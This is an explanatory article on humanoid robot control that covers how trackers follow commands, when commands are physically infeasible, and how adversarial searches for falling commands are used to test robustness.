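# Searching for commands and reference motions that make humanoid robots fall

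## How humanoid robots receive and follow commands

A humanoid robot has two legs, two arms and a torso, like a person, and stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance. Most current humanoids split control into two layers. The upper layer, the *command source*, decides what the robot should do next. It can be a person with a gamepad, a planning program or an AI model. The lower layer, the *tracker*, is a neural network that combines each *command* with readings from the robot's sensors and works out where every joint should go while keeping the robot on its feet.

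The tracker may not be able to carry out every command it receives. Some commands make the robot fall, even on a flat floor with nobody pushing it. Researchers try to find these commands in advance. They sometimes use a computer search that looks for commands that cause falls, but more often they run a tracker through thousands of recorded human movements and note where it fails.

### The two layers

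Speed is one reason for the split. A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is an AI model that maps camera images and an instruction in words to robot actions or commands. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reports that large VLAs run at a few hertz, meaning a few outputs per second. The largest version of RT-2, the first VLA, ran at one to three hertz. A robot that has begun to tip generally needs corrections more often than that.

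The available data is another reason to separate the layers. Demonstrations of a task mostly record poses and paths of movement, which are enough to teach an upper layer what to do. Producing the right forces without falling is a separate problem, which the humanoid system in *HWAM* (2026) handles with an existing tracker.

*SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a large tracker that NVIDIA built for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints. Four loops run at once on the robot's own computer. One reads the operator's input 100 times a second. Another plans the next second or two of movement, up to 10 times a second. The tracker runs 50 times a second, and a fourth loop resends its latest output to the motors 500 times a second. At each step, the tracker takes in a ten-step history of the joint angles and speeds, the body's rate of rotation, the direction of gravity and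 its own previous outputs, plus an encoded version of the upcoming part of the command. It then outputs 29 target angles for the joints.

A simple controller at each joint then converts the target into a torque, by a rule that Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026), in *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, write as

τ = K_p (q_target − q) − K_d q̇

where q is the joint's present angle, q̇ its speed, K_p a stiffness and K_d a damping constant. The joint behaves like a damped spring whose far end the tracker moves about, up to the limit of the motor's strength. If the spring is soft, the target can lie well away from where the joint ends up. Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondMimic*, treat the target purely as a means of producing the right torque.

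So the tracker has some freedom in how it carries out a command. If a command combines moving the trunk with reaching for an object, the tracker may change the trunk movement to keep the robot balanced. The hand then takes a different path to the object, as in an example from *HWAM*.

Some builders finish the tracker before they train the upper layer. In *VioLA* (2026), a general-purpose model chooses body and hand motions, and a frozen controller, whose weights no longer change, turns them into joint commands. The controller therefore cannot learn from the commands the model produces. *HITCH* (2026) adds a planner between the model and the tracker. A vision-language model issues a call that sets the body, hands, walking and gaze, the planner turns the call into a whole-body reference, and the tracker follows that reference at 50 Hz. Some systems have no separate layers. SENTINEL, one of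 the end-to-end designs in Kadam and Parsa's survey, maps language and the robot's sensed state directly to joint actions.

### Three kinds of command

A *velocity command* sets the robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds. With SONIC, an operator pushes a gamepad stick and the robot walks in that direction. The interface accepts speeds from 0 to 6 m/s.

A *pose target* sets a position for part of the body. In SONIC's lighter virtual-reality mode, the operator wears a headset and holds two controllers, and the robot receives a waist height and positions for its head and both wrists. For example, a command could lower the waist and move both wrists forward.

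A *reference motion* is a timed sequence of whole-body poses, such as a recorded roundhouse kick stored as one set of joint angles for every fiftieth of a second.

One kind of command is often converted into another before it reaches the tracker. SONIC's planner turns the gamepad's velocity command into 0.8 to 2.4 seconds of reference motion, which the tracker follows. In virtual-reality mode, the planner supplies the leg motion while the operator supplies the head and hand motion. A VLA can also drive SONIC through a *motion token*, a compressed code of 64 numbers that represents whole-body motion, with 14 more for the finger joints. The tracker may therefore receive something quite different from what the person or model issued, and a fault can enter in either the original command or the tracker's input.

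### How a tracker learns

Training starts with recordings of people. Luo and colleagues began with about 700 hours of motion capture of performers walking, dancing, gesturing, fighting with swords, using tools and shuffling like zombies.

A person and a G1 differ in height, limb length and joints, so the next step is *retargeting*, which converts each human motion to the robot's proportions. Careless retargeting produces references with a foot below the floor or an arm through the chest. *Retargeting Matters* (Araujo and colleagues, 2025) trained trackers on the output of several retargeting methods and found that retargeting needed to avoid foot penetration, self-intersection and sudden jumps in velocity. SONIC's pipeline uses that paper's method, GMR, among others. *ReActor* (2026) retargets inside a physics simulation, where contact between body parts has physical effects. After retargeting,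 Luo and colleagues removed motions that the G1 could not execute, such as stair climbing and seated activities. That left 611 hours, or 317,189 clips.

The network then trains in simulation by reinforcement learning. It tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make well-rewarded actions more likely. SONIC's full training run used 128 graphics processors for seven days, with 4,096 simulated robots on each.

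Liao and colleagues set out the cycle whose settings SONIC adapts. An episode begins partway through a clip, with the simulated robot already in the reference pose and moving at the reference speed, apart from a small random disturbance. The tracker acts, the simulator advances, and the tracker collects a reward for closeness to the reference. Each closeness term has the form

r = exp(−e/σ²)

where e is the mean squared error over the relevant body parts and σ sets how quickly the reward fades. In SONIC the term with the most weight covers the head, wrists and ankles, with σ at 0.1 m. If all five are 10 cm out of place, the term drops to 37% of its maximum; at 20 cm it is down to about 2%. Penalties discourage abrupt changes of action, joints beyond their limits and unwanted contacts.

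The episode stops early if the height or tilt of the torso or pelvis departs too far from the reference, or if a hand or foot is at the wrong height. SONIC's reward has no term for staying upright as such, so the robot learns to balance largely because a fall ends the episode and it gets no further reward. But the same rule also stops a robot that stands safely still while the reference goes down into a deep crouch, so this kind of training never rewards a tracker for not following a dangerous command.

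Two further measures make the practice harder. Adaptive sampling divides the clips into one-second pieces and starts more episodes near the pieces where the tracker has been failing. Randomised physics varies the simulated world so that the tracker does not depend on one exact floor or robot. For SONIC, the coefficient of static friction ranges from 0.3 to 1.6, the centre of mass shifts by up to 10 cm, and random pushes change the robot's horizontal velocity by up to 0.5 m/s along each axis. The commands are randomised too, with target positions jittered by up to 5 cm horizontally and target joint angles by up to 0.1 radian. SONIC has thus practised on slightly corrupted commands, but the corruption is random rather than chosen to do the most harm.

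### Inside and outside the training set

The network is trained only on the training clips and their jittered copies, so reinforcement learning shapes its output for commands like those. For a command unlike them, called *out of distribution*, the output is whatever the network extrapolates.

A tracker can perform very well on motions outside its training set. Luo and colleagues held back 7,016 clips from 182 sub-categories of movement that appear nowhere in the training set, and SONIC tracked 99.6% of them in simulation. It also tracked 97.2% of PHUMA, a public collection of 68,326 motions that other researchers retargeted with a different method. However, all these test clips derive from human movement, so a real person did something close to each of them under real gravity.

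A command source does not guarantee that the robot can follow its commands without falling. SONIC's gamepad interface accepts commands of 6 m/s, but in simulated tests the robot's survival rate stayed near 100% only up to about 4 m/s. The planner includes a filter that behaves like a damped spring, partly to soften abrupt commands such as an instant reversal from 6 m/s forward to 6 m/s backward. In the virtual-reality mode, an operator can combine almost any hand position with almost any walking direction, including combinations that no performer recorded.

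A VLA adds its own prediction errors. Luo and colleagues compared a VLA that issued motion tokens with one that issued explicit body poses, on three tasks. The robot completed an average of 68% of trials with tokens and 27% with poses. On the hardest task, carrying a soda can to a pedal bin, it completed 60% with tokens and 0% with poses. The explicit poses produced jerky motion. Luo and colleagues think small prediction errors in the poses grow into large tracking failures. This is plausible, but they also say tokens are easier for a VLA to learn, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. They ran 10 to 20 trials per task and counted completed tasks, not falls.

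Liao and colleagues use the term "planning-control gap" for the problem of a planner producing out-of-distribution motions that the controller cannot track robustly. SONIC's random jitter and spring filter narrow this gap, but Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the tracker may still lose balance under more extreme conditions or in very dynamic motions.

### What counts as success

A robot can avoid falling without staying close to the reference, but researchers use *success rate* to report both. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman call a trial successful if the torso never touches the ground. They ran a tracker and seven variants of it on 1,024 simulated clips. Every version scored 100%, even though the variant with no memory of recent states had a 50% larger error in body orientation than the standard version.

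*MimicAll* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts falling separately from losing the reference motion. One of its G1 trackers followed seven of eleven 30-second clips to the end but stayed up in eight, so in at least one clip it lost the reference without falling. Because some references include lying on the floor, the paper counts ground contact with the pelvis, spine, torso or head as a fall only if it lasts 0.2 seconds and the reference has no such contact at about that moment.

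Most papers use closeness thresholds, and the thresholds vary. Examples include *DiPLO* (2026), on walking while moving objects; *Any2Any* (2026), on transferring a tracker between robots; *Ada-BFM* (2026), on contact with objects and terrain; and *Athena-WBC* (2026), by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues at the robot maker XPENG.

| Study | A trial fails when |
|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | the height of the pelvis or an end-effector, such as a hand, is off by more than 0.25 m |
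| *DiPLO* | the height of the torso, a wrist or an ankle is off by more than 0.25 m (a "robot fall"), or the object drops |
| *Any2Any* | root height is off by more than 0.25 m, orientation by about 46°, or the height of any tracked body part by more than 0.3 m |
| *Ada-BFM* | the body parts are on average more than 0.5 m from their reference positions in the room |
| Jiang and colleagues | root height is off by 0.20 m, heading by 0.50 radian, or any key body part by 0.50 m |
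| Li and colleagues | a body part is off by 0.8 m or 1.6 radians for 0.1 s, ignoring horizontal drift and heading |
| Amadio and Mingo Hoffman | the torso touches the ground |

A robot that performs a whole dance correctly but drifts 60 cm to one side fails under the *Ada-BFM* rule but passes under SONIC's. If a robot stands firmly with one wrist 30 cm too low, *DiPLO* counts this as a "robot fall", while Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's test does not count it as a failure.

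The choice of threshold can reverse a ranking. Jiang and colleagues recomputed success rates while scaling all their thresholds up and down together. At the default thresholds, a tracker trained without a penalty for effort or jerkiness beat their final tracker on one test set, 99.46% to 99.26%. When they averaged success over the range of thresholds, giving strict ones more weight, the final tracker scored higher, 0.803 to 0.781.

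SONIC's success rate also depends on the simulator. On the same 7,016 clips and by the same rule, it scored 99.6% in Isaac Lab and 98.5% in MuJoCo, or roughly 28 failures against 105. On a physical G1, it completed 123 of 124 motions with one attempt at each, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4% on similar motions.

Average tracking errors need similar caution. If trials stop at failure, a poor tracker's average error is measured mostly on the easy start of each clip, so the evaluation in *HIGenNTO* (2026) runs every attempt to the end. SONIC's average position error of about 24 mm on the held-back clips covers only the motions it tracked successfully.

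Rates from different papers therefore cannot be compared directly. Jiang and colleagues rebuilt SONIC's training recipe for an 80 kg XPENG humanoid and measured rates of 98.2% on one set of unseen clips and 91.8% on a harder set. These rates could differ from 99.6% because of the robot, the clips, the thresholds or the rebuilt code. A shared protocol only partly solves this problem. Luo and colleagues tested BeyondMimic's tracker under SONIC's rule and measured 82.0%, compared with 98.5% for SONIC, but they caution that the trackers were trained on different data.

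The choice of test commands may be the largest influence on how often a robot falls. Luo and colleagues tested OpenHomie, a controller specialised for walking, on velocity commands from 0 to 5 m/s. It survived 43% of the runs. In a separate test with commands of at most 2 m/s, a version trained on eight graphics processors survived 95%.

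## What makes a command impossible to follow

A fall in a test shows that one tracker failed on one command, but not why. The command may have been impossible for any controller to follow. Another tracker might have followed it, or the same tracker might have done so if the command had come half a second later. Each explanation calls for a different fix, but a count of falls does not distinguish between them.

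### Three cases

A *physically infeasible* command is one that no controller could make the robot follow, given its body, motors and contacts with the ground. An extreme example is the "antigravity lean", a dance move that needs special shoes or a harness. *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (Morton, Mohnot and Pavone, 2026) uses this move to test a safety check.

Ordinary motion libraries contain many milder violations. *OmniTrack* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) measured penetration at 20.3% and floating at 2.5% in one set of retargeted motions, and at 67.7% and 3.3% in another. A robot cannot exactly reproduce a reference that puts a foot 2 cm below the floor, but it may follow that reference quite easily if small deviations are allowed. When Li and colleagues had a simulated robot act out the same motions within its real torque limits, the penetration and floating disappeared,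 and the joints ended up only about 2 cm from their original positions on average. Whether a command is feasible therefore depends on how closely the robot has to match it.

An *untrackable* command is one that a particular tracker cannot follow without falling, although another controller could. In the *OmniTrack* experiments, Li and colleagues trained four trackers on identical data and tested them on 24 difficult clips with a lot of fast movement and contact. The success rates were 48%, 59%, 70% and 85%, so the robot was capable of some of the motions that the weakest tracker failed to follow.

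A command that is safe on its own can also be dangerous in the robot's current state or straight after the previous command. For example, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that a humanoid can fall if it halts too aggressively for its balance controller to recover. Most industrial machines, by contrast, can always stop safely.

Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, measured how much a robot's ability to stop safely depends on its starting state. They trained a controller to stop a Unitree G1 and tested it from 179,650 simulated states taken from recordings of human motion. It stopped the robot safely from 96.4% of them. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 m/s and dropped between 2 and 3 m/s. In 59 motion clips, they then issued the stop close to the moment that a learned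 estimate rated most dangerous, ten times per clip. The robot stopped every time on 45 clips and failed every time on the three with the highest danger estimates.

A physical G1 gave similar results at the extremes. It failed 28 of 30 stops on the most dangerous clip and between one and three of 30 on each of the three easiest. However, Long and colleagues did not record the robot's pose, so they inferred these failures from their own danger estimators. The hardware result is therefore weaker confirmation than directly measured failures would be.

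Long and colleagues note that a robot may pass through states in which it seems unable to stop immediately, but that continuing the movement would bring it back to a state from which it could stop.

Floor friction also affects whether a robot can stop safely. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, define the safety of a stop as the probability that a given fallback controller, starting from the present state, reaches a stable stance without a fall, forbidden collision or joint-limit violation. When they raised the floor friction in simulation, the share of unsafe stops rose from 30.5% to 36.8%, which they attribute to the robot tipping over the edges of its feet as it braked. Most of the unsafe stops in their task were upper-body collisions, though, so these percentages are not fall rates.

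Whether a command is feasible depends on the robot's starting state. If the robot is running fast, an immediate stop may be impossible for every controller or only for the one in use.

### How far a robot can lean

Simple mechanics can settle some cases. Treat the robot as a rigid board hinged at the ankles, with its centre of mass 0.7 m from the ankle and its toes 0.12 m in front of it. To hold a pose, the robot needs the upward force of the ground to act directly below its centre of mass, and that force can act only where the feet touch the floor. At a forward lean of θ, the centre of mass is 0.7 sin θ metres ahead of the ankle. The robot can therefore hold the lean only if

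0.7 sin θ ≤ 0.12

which gives sin θ ≤ 0.171, or a lean of about 10 degrees. Beyond that, the heels lift and the board topples over its toes. No controller can change this, because the limit comes from the length of the foot. Weak motors could make the limit stricter. A 35 kg robot at the edge of its toes needs about 41 newton-metres of torque from its ankles.

Unlike a rigid board, a real robot can bend at the hips and push its pelvis backward, which lets the torso tilt much further while the centre of mass stays over the feet. It can also swing its arms back, take a step or put a hand on a table. The limit applies only to leans the robot has to hold. A walking robot's centre of mass regularly leaves the area above its feet, and the next step keeps it from falling.

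Whether a command is feasible therefore depends on its form. A pose target of 20 degrees of torso tilt is probably feasible, because the tracker can move the hips freely. A reference motion that holds the body straight at 20 degrees for three seconds is infeasible if the tolerance is too tight to let the robot bend.

### How quickly a robot can stop

The usual model for stopping is the *linear inverted pendulum*. It puts all of the robot's mass at one point, which moves at a constant height z₀ on top of a massless leg. If the mass is a distance x from the foot, it accelerates away from the foot at

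ẍ = (g/z₀) x

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. In 2006 Pratt, Carff and colleagues, in *Capture Point*, used the fact that one quantity stays constant in this model for as long as the foot stays put:

E = ½ẋ² − (g/2z₀) x²

Suppose that the mass is moving toward the foot. If E is positive, it passes over the foot and keeps going. If E is negative, it stops short and falls back. If E is exactly zero, it comes to rest above the foot. Setting E to zero gives the distance ahead at which the robot must place its foot in order to stop:

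x = v √(z₀/g)

This place on the ground is the *capture point*. For a robot moving at 1 m/s with its centre of mass 0.7 m above the ground, the capture point is about 0.27 m ahead of the centre of mass.

*Instantaneous Capture Input for Balancing the Variable Height Inverted Pendulum* (2021) states that the pendulum can stop without a step only if the capture point lies inside the *support polygon*, the outline around the feet on the ground. If this robot's centre of mass is above its ankles when the stop command arrives, the toes are only 0.12 m ahead of the centre of mass, so the robot has to step if it is moving faster than 0.45 m/s.

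The capture point also moves farther away while the robot is stepping. If the free foot takes 0.3 seconds to land and the robot presses down through the toes of the other foot throughout, the same equations put the capture point 0.57 m ahead of the supporting ankle at landing. If the tracker reacts late, the robot has to take an even longer step.

Friction sets another limit. In the pendulum model, the ratio of horizontal to vertical force at the foot equals x/z₀. Even if the robot could place its foot 0.27 m ahead instantly, it would need a friction coefficient of at least 0.38 to avoid slipping. SONIC's training floors had friction coefficients as low as 0.3, so this one-step stop would fail on some of them.

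A robot walking at 1 m/s can follow a velocity command of zero on most floors, because the command does not limit how many steps the robot takes to stop. The same robot cannot follow a reference motion that freezes it at once with its feet side by side. An operator sends the first by releasing a gamepad stick, and a planner can send the second by repeating its last pose, though both may be meant to stop the robot.

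The pendulum model's largest restriction, according to *Dynamic Walking* (2020), is that the centre of mass stays at a constant height. The model also treats the body as a point mass, which cannot rotate, while a person who is about to fall lunges or windmills their arms. When Pratt and colleagues added a flywheel to represent this, the capture point grew into a region, so a real robot has more places to step than the simple formula suggests. However, the formula also omits the limits of the motors and the weight of the swinging leg, both of which make stopping harder. At 3 m/s, it roughly estimates that the capture point is 0.8 m ahead, which is more than the height of the centre of mass. This is consistent with the drop that Long and colleagues saw between 2 and 3 m/s, although their robot could take several steps.

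Capture points for general legged models are very hard to compute, as *Quadruped Capturability and Push Recovery via a Switched-Systems Characterization of Dynamic Balance* (2022) notes, so engineers cannot simply replace the pendulum model with a model of the full robot.

### Showing that a command was feasible

Most falls are less clear-cut than a 20-degree lean. Showing that a command was feasible requires a *witness*, which is another controller or an optimised trajectory that follows the same command from the same starting state without falling. This idea already appears in the older literature on balance. Pratt and colleagues define a "safe feasible trajectory" as one that obeys the robot's dynamics, stays within the power of its actuators and contains no fallen state. *Capturability-Based Analysis and Control of Legged Locomotion* (Koolen, 2011) uses the *viability kernel*, the set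 of all states from which the robot can avoid ever falling. A state is N-step capturable if the robot can come to a stop from it in N steps or fewer without falling.

Because a command is feasible if at least one controller can follow it, a single success proves feasibility. Infeasibility is harder to prove, because even a hundred controllers that all fail may share a weakness, especially if they learned from similar data. Proving it requires an argument that covers every controller, like the one about the length of the foot. Many commands will have neither a successful controller nor such an argument, and these should be labeled "undecided".

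A witness also has to follow the command. Otherwise a controller that ignores its input and stands still would count as a witness for nearly every command that starts from standing.

Li, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation*, found witnesses by search. In one of their tests, SONIC controlled a simulated G1 through a ten-second dance while a horizontal force pushed the pelvis for a tenth of a second. A trial failed if the pelvis dropped below 0.35 m or the body tilted more than about 75 degrees. They increased the push until the robot fell. One of the pushes they selected could change the 35 kg robot's speed by 2.25 m/s. They then fixed the dance and the push, and searched for a correction of about 0.4 seconds to the 29 joint targets that would prevent the fall. The search ran eight rounds of eight candidates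 using the *cross-entropy method*, which tries a batch of candidates, keeps the best few and draws the next batch from around them.

With the corrections, the robot survived a push that had toppled it under SONIC alone, so its body and motors were capable of surviving that push. Li and colleagues then tested the corrections on 192 pushes they had not used in the search, covering two motions on each of two simulated humanoids, and found 62 more recoveries than with SONIC alone. It is still unknown whether the robots could have survived the pushes that caused failures even with the corrections, because a larger search might have found a way.

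Here a push caused the fall, and the command was an ordinary dance. The same procedure would work for a command that may be impossible to follow, by holding the command fixed and searching over responses to it.

A controller's success in simulation is weaker evidence that a real robot could follow a command if the controller used information the robot would lack. The controller that produced the feasible motions in *OmniTrack* had access to the robot's global position, velocities and ground contacts, without sensor noise. Its success shows that the robot's body can perform a motion, but not that any controller could manage it with a real robot's sensors. The push-recovery search could also use the timing of the push, but Li, Liu and Zhao accepted a correction only if the finished controller then reproduced the recovery from its own observations. This is stronger evidence that the original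 tracker was at fault. Both results come from simulation, so they are only as reliable as the simulated floor and motors.

### Searching for a command that causes a fall

An *adversary* is a search procedure or learned policy that chooses inputs in order to cause a failure. Its task is an optimisation problem. Let x_t be the state of the robot and its tracker at time t, including joint angles, speeds, contacts and the tracker's memory. Let c_t be the command. The tracker π turns them into joint targets, and the physics f produces the next state:

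x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t, c_t), w_t)

Here w_t stands for noise and other chance effects. The adversary looks for the command sequence c that achieves

max over c in B of Pr[ x_t is in F for some t ≤ T ]

F is the set of fallen states and T is the length of the trial. B is the *search budget*, the set of command sequences that the adversary may issue. The problem is closed-loop because the tracker reacts to every command, and its reaction changes the effect of the next one. The adversary generally has to run a sequence to find out whether it causes a fall.

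The budget normally limits both the size of a command and its rate of change:

|c_t| ≤ ε and |c_t − c_{t−1}| ≤ δ

*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained an adversary against controllers for a four-legged robot. In the main tests, each input could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds, so going from zero to full size took at least 0.2 seconds. Without such a limit, an adversary would soon find the instant reversal from full speed forward to full speed backward, which engineers already know to avoid.

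Nothing in the formula excludes infeasible commands. This is a minor problem for velocity commands in a modest range, but a serious one for reference motions, because the easiest way to make a tracker fall is to ask for something impossible. One remedy would be to include a witness in the objective. If ρ is a second, stronger controller, the adversary can maximise

Pr[fall under π] − Pr[fall under ρ]

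with the condition that ρ also stays close to the command. This favours commands that topple the tracker but not the stronger controller. It would miss any weakness that the two have in common.

#### Scores that point toward a fall

A fall is a yes-or-no event. If nearly every command the adversary tries leaves the robot standing, they all score zero, and the adversary learns nothing about which one came closest. Designers therefore add a *dense score*, which changes at every moment of the trial. Shi and colleagues used

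r = c₁ g_z + c₂ (ω_x² + ω_y²) + c₃ Σ_j max(0, |τ_j|/τ_lim,j − 1)

The first term rises as the trunk tips over, since g_z is −1 when the robot stands level. The second rewards shaking, measured by how fast the trunk rolls and pitches. The third rewards any joint torque τ_j above its limit. The adversary's training converged in 240 rounds with all the terms, 650 without the tilt and shaking terms, and 720 without the torque term. The adversary still found ways to make the robot fall when these terms were removed.

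These terms suit a four-legged robot, whose trunk should stay roughly level. A humanoid that bows on command would score highly for tilt while in no danger. Better measures for whole-body motion would be tilt relative to the reference, or how far the capture point lies outside the feet. A learned danger estimate is another candidate. In the stopping tests by Long and colleagues, a clip's peak danger estimate had a rank correlation of 0.69 with its failure rate, so the estimate is useful but far from perfect.

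#### The smallest command that fails

The search can also measure robustness as the smallest budget ε within which some command sequence makes the robot fall. A larger value means a more robust tracker. Shi and colleagues approximated this value by shrinking the adversary's range until the controller could withstand the attacks.

The result is an upper bound on the smallest ε that makes the robot fall, because a better adversary might succeed with less. A budget that covers both walking speed and arm angles must also weigh metres per second against radians, and the ranking of two trackers could depend on that weighting.

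Scaling one failing command down until the robot survives gives a less reliable number. A larger budget contains every command in a smaller one, so the worst case cannot improve as ε grows, but a single command can become less dangerous when scaled up. A turn might topple the robot at 60% of full speed, be harmless at 80% and topple it again at 100%, if the robot's steps land differently. For the same reason, Li, Liu and Zhao report the strength of a push as a bracket between a tested success and a tested failure, without assuming that there is only one boundary.

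### What each kind of search needs

Random sampling needs only a simulator, a range of commands and a rule for detecting falls. The trials are independent, so thousands can run at once. However, it rarely finds falls that depend on unlikely combinations of commands. If a fall requires ten successive commands that each lie in the worst tenth of the range, a random sequence will contain them once in ten billion attempts, on average.

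Black-box optimisation, such as the cross-entropy method, learns from earlier trials without access to the tracker's weights. It needs a dense score and a compact description of the command, perhaps a few dozen numbers. Each correction in the push-recovery search had 29 numbers on the G1, and 64 trials were enough to find one that worked. A two-second reference motion for 29 joints at 50 frames per second has 2,900 numbers, and few optimisers would make much progress on that many in 64 trials. The result is normally one fixed sequence that works from one starting state.

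A learned adversary is a neural network that observes the robot and picks the next command. For example, it can time a command for when the robot is on one leg. Training it requires a full reinforcement-learning setup, with a carefully designed score and many simulated trials. Shi and colleagues found that each training run tended to settle on one method of attack, so finding a second weakness may require another run with different settings.

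For whole-body motion, the adversary can search the *latent space* of a motion generator, the short codes that the generator expands into complete movements. It then searches over something like 64 numbers, as in SONIC's motion tokens, instead of thousands, and the results tend to look like human movement. The search requires a trained generator and can find only motions that the generator can produce. A plausible-looking motion can still be physically infeasible, so this method needs witnesses as much as any other.

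All four methods also have to choose starting states, and the adversary learns little from most of them. To train a monitor that predicts unsafe stops, Sun and colleagues sampled more densely around the states that an earlier version had misjudged. With 7,339 simulated stops, the monitor detected 87.9% of unsafe states, against 78.3% for one trained on 7,212 evenly spaced stops. Part of that difference may come from variety, because the first monitor's states came from 54 recorded runs and the second's from 30. Evenly spaced sampling from all 54 runs reached 89.2% but needed 12,564 stops, so targeted sampling appears to have cut the simulation by about 40% with nearly the same detection rate.

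### When a search finds no failure

A fall shows that the tracker fails on that command, in that simulator and from that starting state. A search that finds no falls shows much less. If 1,000 random commands cause no falls, then with 95% confidence, fewer than about 0.3% of commands drawn the same way would cause one. The worst command in the range could still cause a fall.

Shi and colleagues tested a robot with pushes rather than commands. Four standard tests with random pushes of up to 100 newtons along each axis never toppled a simulated four-legged robot in 1,000 trials. A learned adversary using the same range of forces toppled it every time.

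A stronger adversary can still miss weaknesses. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues deliberately left sideways pushes out of a controller's training, which made it weak to pushes from both sides. Their first adversary found only the weakness to pushes from the left. They found the weakness on the right after retraining the controller and training a second adversary against it. Planting a weakness is a sensible way to check any search, since a method that misses a known fault deserves little trust when it finds none. But a method can pass this check and still miss part of the fault, as the first run did here.

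Proving safety requires showing that no command in the budget leads to a fall from any permitted starting state. In principle, *reachability analysis* can do this by computing every state the robot could reach. The computation grows so quickly with the number of joints that Sun and colleagues call the exact version intractable for humanoids. Researchers can give only much narrower guarantees. Li, Liu and Zhao prove that their added corrections leave a recorded success unchanged, but the proof assumes a deterministic simulation that starts from the same state, and it covers only the recorded runs.

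## Experiments that attack velocity commands

A velocity command has only three numbers. At modest speeds, a robot that is standing or walking steadily can physically follow almost any combination of them. If it falls, the cause is more likely to be the tracker than the command.

The most detailed attack on velocity commands used a four-legged robot, so it is only indirect evidence about humanoids. Some older and simpler tests on two-legged robots provide more direct evidence.

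### A learned adversary for a four-legged robot

Shi and colleagues attacked two controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The simpler one is an open-source network that uses only the robot's current joint and body readings. The stronger one has a memory and senses the height of the terrain around the robot. A robotics team used it in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition held in tunnels and caves, and it rarely fails in the field.

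Against the stronger controller, the adversary could tamper with three kinds of input:

| Input | Limit |
|---|---|
| Velocity command | 0.5 m/s forward, backward or sideways, and 0.5 rad/s of turning |
| The robot's estimate of its own orientation | an error of 3° in roll, pitch or yaw |
| Forces on the feet | 15 newtons |

The adversary could change the velocity command by at most a tenth of the maximum every 0.02 seconds. It therefore needed at least 0.4 seconds to go from full speed forward to full speed backward, an acceleration of 2.5 m/s². Shi and colleagues chose limits based on what a robot might meet in real use. For example, they compared the robot's orientation estimate with motion capture on a flat indoor floor and found peak errors of almost 3°.

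The adversary received the same readings as the controller and chose new values at every step. It was trained to achieve

max over θ of E[ Σ_t γ^t (r_t − 1_alive) ] − λ Π_i ‖θ_i‖_∞

where θ stands for the adversary's weights and γ makes later steps count slightly less. The term 1_alive equals 1 at every step until the robot fails, so the adversary loses a point for each 0.02 seconds that the robot stays up. The term r_t is the dense score described earlier. In the settings used to cause falls, its tilt term was worth at most 0.1 per step, so it could guide the adversary toward a fall without making a tilted robot more valuable than a fallen one.

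The last term is a smoothness penalty. Without it, the adversary tended to switch each input between its two extremes, which could topple the robot but didn't resemble real sensor errors. For each layer i of the network, ‖θ_i‖_∞ is the largest total weight feeding into any one neuron. The product over all layers limits how much a small change in the adversary's input can change its output. λ sets the penalty's strength.

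### Commands alone did not topple it

Shi and colleagues trained separate adversaries for every combination of the three kinds of input: commands, orientation errors, and foot forces. Within the limits, no single kind toppled the stronger controller, but any two together did, as did all three.

A likely reason is that the inputs use up the same safety margin. If the robot misjudges which way is up by 3°, it balances around the wrong vertical, and a command to accelerate in an unfavorable direction may then make it fall. The experiment did not test this explanation.

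The result does not show that a humanoid would withstand the same commands. A four-legged robot has feet well ahead of and behind its centre of mass, so it can often stop suddenly without taking a step. The humanoid in the earlier pendulum example needs a step to stop from any speed above 0.45 m/s. The limits were also low compared with the speeds that current humanoid interfaces accept, such as SONIC's 6 m/s. Even for ANYmal, the failure of one type of adversary is weak evidence of robustness.

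It also doesn't show that humanoids are vulnerable. The finding most likely to carry over to humanoids is that inputs that are harmless separately can be dangerous in combination. A command test with perfect simulated sensors could therefore overestimate how safe the tracker is on a real robot, where the same command may arrive along with an orientation error.

The adversary could also exploit terrain. On simulated stairs, it steered the robot to the edge and turned it into a bad position before making it fall. On flat ground, it attacked without turning the robot first. A command can therefore be harmful because of where it takes the robot, even if the robot follows it perfectly.

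Shi and colleagues also attacked a controller for another four-legged robot, the Unitree A1. This controller plans movements with a mathematical model of the robot instead of a neural network. With the same limits on commands and orientation errors, the adversary made the robot fall in simulation.

### The test on a physical robot

In the hardware test, Shi and colleagues attacked the robot with only commands and orientation errors, because they could not accurately reproduce the simulated foot forces. With orientation errors of up to 3°, the attack destabilised the real ANYmal on flat ground, as it had in simulation. They stopped the robot just before it hit the floor to avoid damage. When they scaled the orientation errors down to at most 2°, both the real and the simulated robot stayed up.

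The agreement at both 2° and 3° suggests that the simulator represented this weakness well. Real estimation errors reach almost 3°, but they are not deliberately paired with the worst possible command. Shi and colleagues call the risk non-negligible, but they did not measure how often the two occur together in practice.

### Why bad walking is the wrong target

A common way to train an adversary is to give it the exact opposite of the controller's reward, which makes the contest a *zero-sum* game. With this reward, training settled after 320 rounds, but the adversary did not make the robot fall.

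The controller's reward includes terms for staying upright, following the commanded speed, lifting the feet properly and using little torque. A robot that walks badly keeps incurring penalties, and in a zero-sum game the adversary gains from each one. A fall scores zero, so the adversary does better by keeping the robot upright and walking badly.

Removing the adversary's penalty for each step the robot survives had a similar effect. The adversary settled after 280 rounds without causing falls, presumably because it could keep earning points from a robot that shook and strained but stayed up.

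Humanoid trackers like SONIC get most of their reward for following the command closely. An adversary that minimises this reward might learn to cause poor tracking instead of falls, and its failure to topple the robot would then be weak evidence that the robot balances well.

The weights in the score also determine which kind of failure the adversary finds. By changing them, Shi and colleagues trained adversaries that used commands and orientation errors to make the robot's body hit its own front leg or to overload a knee motor.

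### Retraining and attacking again

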